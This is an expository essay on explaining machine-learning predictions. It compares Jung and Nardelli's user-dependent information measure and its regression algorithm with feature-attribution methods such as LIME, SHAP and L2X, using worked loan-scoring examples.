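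Asking people for a forecast doesn't separate the two kinds of knowledge either. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) discusses people who try to guess a language model's answers from its explanations. Suppose a model explains an answer by saying that omnivores can use chopsticks, but it wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores. It may then consistently answer that pigs can't use chopsticks. Someone who knows that pigs are omnivores would wrongly expect a yes because of that true belief, and a number recording the forecast doesn't show the reason for the error. Learning what the model assumes about pigs would help this person, but another general statement about omnivores wouldn't.

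### Where mathematical training comes in

Jung and Nardelli's motivating example is users with different mathematical training, but the summary u doesn't record this difference. If two officers have both read the payment record and only one has a mathematics degree, they still have the same u for every applicant, so I(e; ŷ | u) is the same for both, whatever the explanation.

A user's training can affect the explanation only through the set of explanations the program may choose from. Jung and Nardelli limit this set to keep explanations comprehensible and the computation manageable. In their worked example, an explanation may show at most s features. One could set s lower for the officer without the degree, or exclude formulas, but the theory includes no method for deriving these limits from what a person has studied.

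Another approach is to build the limits into the measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure, intercepted messages tell a reader as much about the enemy's plans in code as they do in plain text, because unlimited computation would break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore specify a set V of the methods that a particular reader can use to turn information into a forecast. The uncertainty that remains is what the best of these methods leaves:

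H_V(ŷ | x) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(ŷ | x) over all methods f in V,

where f(ŷ | x) is the probability that the method gave to the prediction that actually came out. If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's conditional entropy again.

What a user needs is a version that also takes account of what the reader already knows. *Data Checklist* (2024) credits one to a 2021 paper by Hewitt and colleagues, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) has a similar quantity for what a reader can use beyond a known variable. For explanations it would be

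I_V(e → ŷ | u) = H_V(ŷ | u) − H_V(ŷ | u, e).

Suppose the explanation lists the applicant's features and the model's weights, and the reader has to multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. Both officers have 1 bit of uncertainty left after reading the payment record. The explanation removes it for the officer who can do the calculation. The best forecast available to the other officer doesn't change, so the gain is 0. By Shannon's measure, both officers would gain 1 bit.

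This handles the case that motivated Jung and Nardelli, if someone can specify V. Xu and colleagues use classes of machine-learning models, such as linear functions or neural networks, whose limits they can state exactly, but nobody has a comparable list of the methods a loan officer can use.

### The officer who is always wrong

Imagine a bank that accepts half its applicants and an officer who tries to guess each decision. Whenever the model accepts someone, she has guessed a refusal, and whenever it refuses someone, she has guessed an acceptance. With her guess as the summary, u determines ŷ completely, so H(ŷ | u) = 0. The gain from any explanation is then

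I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e) = 0 − 0 = 0.

She gets the same result as a colleague who guesses every decision correctly. By this measure neither of them has anything to learn.

This happens because conditional entropy depends only on which cases share a value of u, not on what the value means, so swapping the labels "accept" and "refuse" makes no difference. In the regression that Jung and Nardelli use, the program multiplies the summary by a number α that it fits to the data. For this officer α would be negative, which corrects her guesses within the program even though she still believes them.

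A user is unlikely to be wrong every time, but smaller errors have the same effect. In the loan model, where an applicant needs 50 points, an officer whose estimates are always exactly 10 points too high wrongly expects a loan for everyone who scores between 40 and 49. He too counts as fully informed, because anyone who knew about his error could subtract 10 from his estimates.

There are reasons to ignore the labels. An observation such as eye spacing has no inherent link to a particular label. Zhang and colleagues use the signal to find out which cases a user considers similar, and the officer with the reversed guesses still sorts the applicants into the correct two groups. If she saw the model's decisions every day, she would presumably notice that her guesses were reversed and switch them. The measure describes what someone could predict from the summary after enough experience with the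 model. That may fit a loan officer after a year in the job, but not an applicant who sees one decision.

If the summary is a forecast, the obvious repair is to score it as one. Ask the user for the probability q of each possible prediction, and take the average of −log₂ q for the predictions that come out. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that people can't expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. An explanation is then worth

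the average of log₂ q_after(ŷ) − log₂ q_before(ŷ).

The table compares this score with the two entropies. For H_V, the set V contains only methods that either ignore the officer's guess or take it at face value with any degree of confidence.

| The officer's forecasts | H(ŷ \| u) | H_V(ŷ \| u) | Average score of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure and always right | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.15 bits |
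| Always 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% sure and always wrong | 0 bits | 1 bit | 3.32 bits |

Limiting V makes the officer who is always wrong equivalent to one who knows nothing. Her score is much worse than that of an officer who knows nothing, which seems right because she would do better by tossing a coin. An explanation that changed her from 90% sure and wrong to 90% sure and right would gain 3.17 bits. The score equals H(ŷ | u) plus a penalty for misjudging what u implies, which the original measure omits. For this officer, the penalty accounts for all 3.32 bits.

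Later work has moved in this direction. In Jung's textbook, *Federated Learning* (2025), users guess the prediction for each case in a test set, and explainability depends on how close the model's predictions come to their guesses, so reversed guesses would count as far off. Hase and Bansal had already scored people's predictions before and after they saw explanations, but by accuracy rather than in bits. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats this two-stage design, with both people and language models making the predictions.

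The practical drawback of scores is that someone must read an explanation before their resulting forecast can be scored. With recorded summaries, a program can estimate the conditional mutual information for thousands of possible explanations and choose among them before showing the user any. It can't do that with scores unless it can also predict how the user will respond.

Guo and colleagues use both kinds of measure, but for people's decisions about the truth rather than their guesses about the model. They first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation on top of people's own decisions. This calculation has the same limitation, since an ideal decision-maker would reverse decisions that were always wrong. They then measure how much people's accuracy changes. For an earlier study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, they calculated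 that most of the explanations could add almost nothing, and people's accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In another study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7.

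## Which explanation tells a given user the most?

Given a user's recorded summary u, Jung and Nardelli propose choosing the explanation that adds the most information about the prediction. The best explanation e* is the one for which

I(e*; ŷ | u) = the largest value of I(e; ŷ | u) over all e in F,

where F is the set of explanations from which the program may choose. Their article came out in May 2020. Jung (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Explainable Machine Learning*, a preprint of the same work, derives an algorithm from this rule.

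For a user who knows nothing, u is the same in every case, so the formula reduces to the ordinary mutual information between the explanation and the prediction. *Learning to Explain* (2018) had already used that quantity to choose features. Users of that method can decide how many features they see, but their knowledge doesn't affect which features it chooses.

### Limiting the choice

If F contained every possible explanation, the rule would be useless. The complete list of features determines the prediction, so showing it removes all the uncertainty, and no other explanation can do better. But the complete list doesn't tell the user which features matter. Karner gives this as the reason for capping the size of an explanation.

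The problem is worse when the prediction is a number on a continuous scale. Stating such a number exactly takes infinitely many bits, so any explanation that determines it gives infinitely many bits to a user who did not already know it. A list of 500 features that determines the number would then score the same as a list of two that does.

In the main case, Jung therefore restricts F to explanations that show the values of at most s features. Explanations could instead show the average of several related features or a similar case for comparison. A larger F can contain more informative explanations, but they may be harder to understand, and the search takes longer. Jung compares this restriction to machine learning, where a program also searches only a limited set of functions for its predictor.

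Someone still has to set the limit s, because showing another feature can never reduce the information. Maximizing information therefore gives no reason to show fewer than s features.

### From information to leftover variance

The rule is hard to apply directly, because calculating the information requires the whole probability distribution of the prediction for every value of u and e. Jung makes it manageable by assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to several variables) and have mean zero. The features may be correlated. The prediction and the summary are both weighted sums of them:

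ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and u = v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ.

The first step turns bits into variances. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the uncertainty of a normal variable depends only on its variance. If the variance is σ², the uncertainty is ½ log₂ σ² plus a constant. The gain from an explanation is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it, so the constant cancels:

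I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log₂ Var(ŷ | u) − ½ log₂ Var(ŷ | u, e) = ½ log₂ [Var(ŷ | u) ÷ Var(ŷ | u, e)].

Here Var(ŷ | u) is the variance of the prediction given u, and Var(ŷ | u, e) is the variance given both u and the explanation e. An explanation that cuts the variance to a quarter provides 1 bit of information.

On this scale, an explanation must account for nearly all the variance to give even a few bits. Karner calculates values for a linear model with independent normal features and a user who starts with no knowledge. Accounting for half the variance gives 0.5 bits, 75% gives 1 bit, 93.75% gives 2 bits, and 4 bits require more than 99.6%. The same figures hold for a user who already knows something, if the percentages refer to the variance that u leaves unexplained.

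Var(ŷ | u) depends on the user but not on the explanation, so the program can ignore it when comparing explanations for one user. Maximizing the information is then the same as minimizing Var(ŷ | u, e).

The third step turns this into regression, the fitting of a formula to data. When all the variables are jointly normal, the best forecast of ŷ from u and the features shown is a weighted sum of them, and the average squared error of that forecast is exactly the leftover variance. If S is the set of features shown, then

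Var(ŷ | u, e) = the smallest average of (ŷ − αu − Σ βᵢxᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the features in S and the program may choose any numbers for α and the βs.

Finally, the program can search for the set and the coefficients together, using sparse regression. It gives every feature a coefficient βᵢ but allows at most s of them to be non-zero. The features with non-zero coefficients are the explanation. The summary u does not count towards the limit, so the regression selects features that improve the forecast beyond what it can get from u alone.

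### Three loan officers

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by

ŷ = 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + x₃,

where x₁ is income, x₂ is time in the current job and x₃ is savings. The bank measures each as a distance from the average, scaled so that its variance is 1, and we will assume that the three are independent and normal. The score has a variance of 2² + 1.5² + 1² = 7.25. The bank may show an officer one feature.

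The first officer knows nothing about the applicants. Showing income removes 4 of the 7.25 and leaves 3.25, so the gain is ½ log₂(7.25 ÷ 3.25) = 0.58 bits. The other two features have smaller weights, and showing either would give a smaller gain.

The second officer already knows the applicant's income, so u = x₁ and the remaining variance is 3.25. Showing income again adds no information. Showing time in the job reduces the variance to 1, all of it from savings, which is a gain of ½ log₂ 3.25 = 0.85 bits.

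The third officer has a general impression of each applicant, which is the sum of income and time in the job: u = x₁ + x₂. She can't tell from it how much is due to either. But this hardly matters, because the model gives them similar weights. Their part of the score is

2x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 1.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.25(x₁ − x₂).

She knows the first term on the right from her impression, and the second has a variance of only 0.125. Savings add a variance of 1, for a total of 1.125. If the bank shows her the income, she can work out the time in the job by subtraction, but this reduces the variance only from 1.125 to 1, a gain of 0.08 bits. Showing her the savings reduces it from 1.125 to 0.125, a gain of ½ log₂ 9 = 1.58 bits. So savings are the best explanation for her, although they have the smallest weight in the model.

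| What the officer knows | Variance left | Gain from income | Gain from time in job | Gain from savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.25 | **0.58 bits** | 0.27 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Income | 3.25 | 0 bits | **0.85 bits** | 0.27 bits |
| Income plus time in job, as one sum | 1.125 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | **1.58 bits** |

Savings remove the same amount of variance, 1, for all three officers, but they give the third more bits because the formula depends on the ratio and she has so little variance left. This doesn't affect which feature is best for a given officer, since less leftover variance always means more bits, but it makes comparisons between officers hard to interpret. For example, an expert whose forecasts are already very close could gain several bits from a detail that changes them by a fraction of a point, while a beginner gains half a bit from the most important fact in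 the file.

The result for the third officer also depends on her impression being exact. Suppose it contains a random error with a variance of 1, perhaps because she reads the files quickly. The variance left before any explanation then rises to 3.17. Income now provides 0.29 bits and savings 0.27, so the bank should show her the income. A program that treated her impression as exact would choose savings and calculate a gain almost six times the true one.

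The regression also produces the coefficients α and β, which are 1.75 and 1 when the third officer sees the savings. Jung's algorithm returns only the list of features. An officer who doesn't know the coefficients could gain less than 1.58 bits, so the bank could reasonably print them next to the savings.

### The algorithm

In practice nobody knows the true averages in the formula, so Jung replaces them with averages over a sample of cases. The procedure is:

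1. Collect m cases. For each one, record the features, the model's prediction and the user's summary.
2. Find the α and the βs, with at most s of the βs different from zero, that make the sum of the squared errors (ŷ − αu − Σ βᵢxᵢ)² over the m cases as small as possible.
3. Return the features whose βs are not zero.

The procedure needs the model's predictions but not its internal workings, so it can run on a model that the bank has bought and can't inspect. It doesn't need the true outcomes either.

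The method does need a summary from the user for every case in the sample. If the summary is a formula, such as an average of several features, a program can compute it. If it is an officer's own judgement, the officer has to judge m applications before receiving a single explanation. A small sample saves work, but some features will then seem to improve the forecast by chance, and the risk grows with the number of candidate features.

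Step 2 is easy when there are few features. With 20 features and a limit of three, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and a computer can fit a regression to every set almost instantly. With 100 features and a limit of five, there are about 75 million sets of five, and with thousands of features an exhaustive search is infeasible.

For large problems, Jung suggests the Lasso, a standard method that replaces the limit on the number of features with a charge for using them. It minimizes

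the sum of (ŷ − αu − Σ βᵢxᵢ)² + λ Σ |βᵢ|,

where λ sets the size of the charge. Raising λ pushes more of the βs to exactly zero, so one can adjust it until about s features remain. A computer can solve this version efficiently because the problem is convex, which means that a search that keeps improving the fit can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. There is again no charge for using u.

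The Lasso may not choose the same features as the exact search. Jung expects it to work when the features are only weakly correlated with one another and with the user summary, and when λ is chosen well. But a useful summary of a person's knowledge will often be strongly correlated with some of the features.

With a different loan model, the Lasso can pick a less informative feature than the exact search does. Let the score be 4x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, and let the officer again know only the sum x₁ + x₂, which has a correlation of 0.71 with income. The variance left in the score is 8.5. Income would reduce it to 4 and savings to 4.5, so the exact search picks income. The Lasso picks savings at every λ that leaves only one feature, because the officer's sum already accounts for half the variance of income. Using the other half requires a larger coefficient on income, and the Lasso penalizes large coefficients.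 The loss is small, 0.46 bits instead of 0.54, but the user sees a different explanation.

### When the assumptions fail

Karner criticizes the algorithm for relying on very simplifying assumptions about the data, the explanations and the user's summary. Real features are rarely normally distributed. For example, a count of late payments is zero for most people. A neural network is also not a weighted sum of its inputs.

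The regression can still run on such data. For a given variance, the normal distribution has the most uncertainty. So if the forecast from u and the chosen features has a small error, the uncertainty left about the prediction must be low, whatever the true distribution is. However, a large error does not show that the uncertainty is high.

Suppose a model marks applicants down for requesting an unusually large or small loan and uses no other information. Loan size then completely determines the score. But if large and small requests are equally common, a straight line through the data is flat, so the regression gives loan size a coefficient of zero. The algorithm therefore drops the feature that is the best possible explanation by Jung and Nardelli's measure. Adding the squared loan size as a feature would fix this case, but one would first have to find out that the model works this way.

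The fault is in the algorithm, not the rule. Conditional mutual information does not require linear relationships or normal distributions, and a program with enough data could estimate it by other means.

### Nothing in the rule forbids repetition

A good explanation for someone who has read the payment record would presumably leave it out. The rule achieves this only indirectly. Repeating a known fact adds no bits, so the program uses places for something else when they are scarce. But the rule does not penalize repetition, as Karner points out about a later version.

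This matters for the second loan officer, who knows the applicant's income. With a limit of two features, the program would show time in the job and savings, which together determine the score. With a limit of three, it could add the income or stop at two, and the rule ranks these options equally. A bank that wants short explanations would have to lower the limit or break such ties in favour of the shorter list.

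Whether repetition is a fault depends on the reader. Showing the income again might help an officer check that the file and the model agree, but bits don't measure this benefit.

### The photograph of Helsinki

Jung's own test of the algorithm uses the aerial photograph of Helsinki. The imagined user knows the average brightness of the pixels around the one the model predicts, and the explanation consists of a few individual pixels.

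The set-up suits the theory because it separates what the user can guess from what is specific to the model. If the model gave every neighbouring pixel the same weight, the average would determine the prediction and there would be nothing to explain. Any pixel the algorithm selects should therefore help show how the model departs from a plain average. For example, the model might rely mainly on the two pixels on either side, which a user who predicts from the average would not expect.

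Photographs are a harder test for the Lasso because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so they are strongly correlated with one another and with their average. With such strong correlations, the Lasso may choose differently from an exact search.

Jung's preprint describes the experiment but prints no results, referring readers to a computer notebook instead. It does not report which pixels the algorithm chose, how many bits they added, or whether a different user summary would have changed the choice. No people took part, since the program calculated the user's summary from the image. The preprint therefore shows how to compute an explanation under the stated assumptions, but its text gives no evidence that the explanation is better than one that ignores the user, even by its own measure.

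That comparison would have been easy to make by running the algorithm twice on the same photograph, once with the average as the summary and once with no summary, and measuring how much information each set of pixels adds to the average. In the loan example, savings gives the third officer 1.58 bits, while income, which the bank would show her if it assumed she knew nothing, gives her 0.08. The example has only three invented features, so it can't show how large the difference usually is.

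### The same features for every case

The algorithm runs once for each user and returns one set of features. The third loan officer would therefore see savings for every applicant, though the amount would vary. The explanation is global in this sense, as Karner says.

Savings are the best choice for the officer on average over all applicants, but they can leave an unusual case unexplained. An applicant might have an income 1.5 above average, time in the job 1.5 below average, and exactly average savings. The officer's impression is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so she expects an average score of 0, but the model gives 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Telling her that the savings are average doesn't change her forecast. Telling her the income instead would let her work out the time in the job and arrive at exactly 0.75.

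The restriction comes from the set F, not the rule. Jung and Nardelli's definition allows any explanation that depends on the features, including one that shows savings for most applicants and income for those whose income and time in the job are far apart. The algorithm can't find such an explanation because it considers only fixed sets of features. Letting the choice vary between applicants, as later local methods do, requires searching through rules for choosing features, which a single sparse regression can't do.

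## How does this differ from feature attribution?

When Jung and Nardelli published their rule, several widely used methods already produced a separate explanation for each applicant. Many were forms of feature attribution, which scores features by their contribution to a prediction. The scores depend on the model, the data and the applicant, but not on who reads them.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the model around a single case with a much simpler one. It divides the input into parts that people recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of a picture. It then

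1. switches off random parts, for example by deleting words, to make many altered versions of the input;
2. runs the model on each version;
3. gives each version a weight, which is smaller the further the version is from the original;
4. fits a weighted sum of at most K parts to the model's outputs.

The coefficients of that sum are the scores. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

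L(h, g, π) + Ω(g).

L is the weighted sum, with weights π, of the squared differences between g and the real model h over the altered versions, and Ω penalizes complexity. For text and pictures, Ω is zero for up to K parts and infinite for more.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and noting how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

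φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only SHAP's scores have three properties at once: they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's scores don't generally have all three, but they equal SHAP's when LIME's regression uses a particular choice of weights.

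For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ).

The three loan officers' model is 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + x₃, and every feature averages zero. An applicant at (1, 1, 1) scores 4.5, which SHAP divides into 2 for income, 1.5 for time in the job and 1 for savings. Every loan officer sees this same ranking, including the one who already knew the sum of income and time in the job and would learn most from the savings.

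SHAP's ranking of the features changes with the applicant. Someone with average income and time in the job, but savings two units below average, gets SHAP values of 0, 0 and −2. SHAP therefore adapts to the applicant but not the officer, the reverse of Jung's algorithm.

### Learning to Explain

The closest relative of the user-dependent method is *Learning to Explain*, or L2X. It looks for the k features that together reveal most about the prediction:

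maximize I(x_S; ŷ) over all rules that choose a set S of k features for each input.

L2X trains two neural networks together. The first takes the whole input and picks k features. The second takes only those features and predicts the model's output, and training adjusts both networks so that this prediction matches the model's as often as possible. Once trained, L2X can explain a new case in a single pass, whereas LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP must run the model thousands of times for each case.

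Jung and Nardelli's objective differs from L2X's only in conditioning on u, so the two coincide when u is constant. The explanations may still differ, because L2X can choose different features for each applicant, while Jung's regression uses the same features for all of them. This flexibility also means that L2X's choice of features can itself reveal the prediction, a fault that Karner calls output encoding.

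| Method | What it shows | Changes with the applicant | Changes with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Signed scores for up to K features | Yes | No |
| SHAP | Signed scores for all features | Yes | No |
| L2X | The values of k features | Which features and their values | No |
| Jung's algorithm | The values of up to s features | Only the values | Yes |

### Is there a hidden audience?

Choosing K, LIME's limit on the number of features in an explanation, involves a guess about readers. Ribeiro and colleagues write that interpretability depends on the audience and that K could be as large as the user can handle, though they keep it constant in their experiments. But K reflects how much people can take in, not what they know, so a doctor and a patient who can each handle five features would get the same five.

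SHAP implies a more definite audience. It starts from the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee describe as the prediction one would make without knowing any features. That suits a reader who knows the model's average score and nothing about this applicant. The rest of the formula involves other readers, because the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what feature i adds for someone who already knows the features in S. SHAP averages this difference over every possible S. In effect, it averages over imaginary readers, including one who knows nothing, one who knows only the income, and so on. Jung and Nardelli's measure is calculated for the actual reader, in bits instead of points.

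A Shapley value averages how much a feature would tell imaginary readers who each know a different set of other features, so it can be wrong for a real reader. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the other features are known. In its example, x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and only x₃ influences the outcome directly. Someone who knows x₃ learns nothing more about the outcome from x₁, but x₁ still gets credit because it would help someone who knew neither x₂ nor x₃.

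Feature attribution could take account of the actual reader by starting from what she already expects. The officer who knows that income and time in the job add up to 2 for the applicant at (1, 1, 1) expects a score of 3.5. If she then learns that the income is 1, she can infer that the time in the job is also 1, but she would have assumed this even split anyway, so her forecast stays at 3.5. Learning the savings raises it to 4.5. Shapley's formula, applied to her forecasts, gives 0 each to income and time in the job and 1 to savings, which ranks savings first.

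*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes a similar approach by choosing the group with which SHAP compares a person. For example, two people with identical records both get lower credit scores than they hoped. One wants to go back to school and the other wants to save more each month, so a different explanation is best for each. The method chooses the comparison group that should lead to the best decision given the person's beliefs and preferences, and it keeps the standard Shapley properties. Feature attributions can therefore depend on the user, although those from standard LIME and SHAP do not.

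### What the scores are good for

Information in bits is never negative, so an applicant who hears that her savings are the most informative feature can't tell whether they raised or lowered her score. From SHAP scores of −2 for savings and +1.5 for time in the job, she can see that her savings lowered her score and her time in the job raised it, and by how much, in the same units as the score. Because everyone's SHAP scores start from the same average, the bank can also compare two applicants directly or average the size of a feature's effect over thousands of them.

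Auditors need to compare explanations across applicants. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) observes that a large score for age or race suggests that the feature strongly influenced the decision, which may raise legal concerns. If explanations also varied with what each applicant already knew, an auditor couldn't tell whether two of them differed because of the model or because of the applicants' knowledge. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses SHAP values in an auditing tool called the Equal Treatment Inspector. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses them to monitor models when true outcomes are unavailable.

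Attribution can also expose faults that nobody was looking for. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would probably have failed on posts from other sources.

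### A feature the model ignores

The user-dependent method can fail badly in cases where some forms of attribution do not. Suppose a bank's model is ŷ = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, independent and each with a variance of 1. The file also contains x₃, another lender's score for the applicant, which equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The model does not use x₃. The bank may show only one feature to a user who knows nothing about the applicant.

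The prediction has a variance of 2. Showing either income or savings reduces the variance to 1, a gain of ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Showing the other lender's score reduces it to 2 × 0.1 ÷ 2.1 = 0.095, a gain of ½ log₂ 21 = 2.2 bits. The method therefore picks the other lender's score, the one feature that has no effect on the prediction.

The other lender's score is the right choice for anticipating the prediction, just as a barometer is a good guide to rain, but it is not the reason for the prediction. A refused applicant who believed it was might try to raise that score without changing her income or savings, and this bank would refuse her again.

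L2X can make the same mistake, since it has the same objective for this user. The choice of feature also depends on what the user already knows. For an officer who has seen the income, the prediction has a remaining variance of 1, all from savings. Showing her the savings reduces this to zero, while showing her the other lender's score leaves 0.09, so the method now picks savings, a feature that the model uses. Allowing two features also solves the problem, because income and savings together determine the prediction exactly.

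Letting the program show only features that affect the model's output would not fully solve this problem. The program could test each feature by changing it alone and running the model again, but this would rule out only features with no effect at all. If the model gave the other lender's score a weight of 0.001, the program could still show that score, which would provide far more bits than income or savings.

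### True to the model or true to the data?

SHAP has its own version of this problem, because there are two ways to calculate v(S), the expected prediction when only some features are known. The observational way averages over people who resemble the applicant on the known features. The interventional way fixes the known features at the applicant's values and draws the others from the data as if they were unrelated. If the features really are independent, both give the same scores. For an applicant with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2 in the ignored-feature example, they disagree:

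| Calculation | Income | Savings | Other lender's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

Observational SHAP ranks the ignored feature first, as the user-dependent method did, because both rely on what a known feature implies about the others. In this sense, conditional mutual information is an observational measure.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither calculation is right in general. The interventional one can put impossible people into the model, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The observational one can credit features that aren't inputs to the model. The researchers trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from the records of 25,535 Americans, without using body mass index. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index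 a share of the credit, because it correlates with features such as waist size. Crediting an excluded feature can be useful, for example, to an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on it indirectly.

Two of their experiments show that the better choice between interventional and observational SHAP values depends on the purpose. In one, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They then set up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ordered the features by interventional values. In the other, they simulated patients' response to a drug so that it depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and tried to recover those genes from a trained model. They recovered more of them using observational values, because these spread credit to related genes that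 the model had left out.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the aim is usually to explain the model itself, which favours the interventional values. An applicant who wants to change a decision has this aim. A user who wants to know what prediction to expect has a different one, which the ignored feature serves and Jung and Nardelli's measure captures. The dispute over SHAP has continued. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* recommends interventional values for models that use few features and observational values for highly correlated inputs, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still calls the choice controversial and tests its auditing tool with both.

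### When the deciding feature scores zero

Avoiding ignored features does not make SHAP's scores reliable. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a tiny model with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, x₁ = 1, so the prediction is 1 whatever x₂ is. Yet if all four rows are equally likely, SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂. The average prediction is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises the expected prediction by 0.25 to 1, but learning x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and learning x₁ then lowers it by 0.25. The two changes from x₁ cancel. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same cancelling effect and notes that it can't happen with measures that are never negative.

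Measuring information in bits identifies the right feature here, x₁. A user who knows nothing has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the prediction. Showing x₁ removes 1 bit, while showing x₂ removes only 0.5. Jung's regression would still select x₂ because x₂ has the stronger linear relationship with the prediction.

SHAP's scores correctly divide up the difference between 0.75 and 1, but they are misleading because people read a score of zero as "this feature didn't matter". Létoffé and colleagues propose a replacement, nuSHAP, which keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They compared the two methods' rankings on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when the top features match perfectly. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small table of iris flowers to 0 on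 pictures of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which is too strong for the simpler tables, but the agreement was poor on most of the others.

### What no reading of the scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

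Suppose someone wants to use such a score to decide whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the prediction. Any way of deciding has a sensitivity (how often it detects one of the two behaviours when it is there) and a specificity (how often it correctly rules that behaviour out). If the model could be any of a reasonably rich class, such as neural networks, then in the worst case

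specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing without looking at the score.

In a model with a single feature, that feature's SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction. If an applicant scores 50 and the average is 40, her income gets +10, whether earning a little more would raise her to 51 or lower her to 49. Her SHAP score also depends on people unlike her. If the model gave higher scores to applicants with very different incomes, the average might rise to 60 and her +10 would become −10, even though predictions for applicants with incomes near hers stayed the same. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that one can use such distant regions to shift SHAP scores at will.

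The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary neural networks, using five tables and three collections of images. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. For linear models, however, all these methods recover the behaviour exactly, so the scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 in the loan example do show what a change in each feature would do.

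Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. For testing whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a prediction, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. Their theorem doesn't cover the user-dependent method, but this is no advantage for someone who wants to change a decision, since a list of informative features doesn't show which way to change them.

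### Rankings that change with retraining

Feature rankings can be unreliable when features are correlated, even if every score is correct. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put all the features in order. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Either feature can largely replace the other, so small random differences in training determine which one the model relies on more. Over 20 training runs on the same data, SHAP may rank income first in about half and the debt ratio first in the rest. A refused applicant could get a different main reason depending on which run the lender kept.

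The core of the proof is that if two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking that reflects each model must change between them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. This gives a steadier account of what the data support, but the average may not describe the particular model that refused an applicant.

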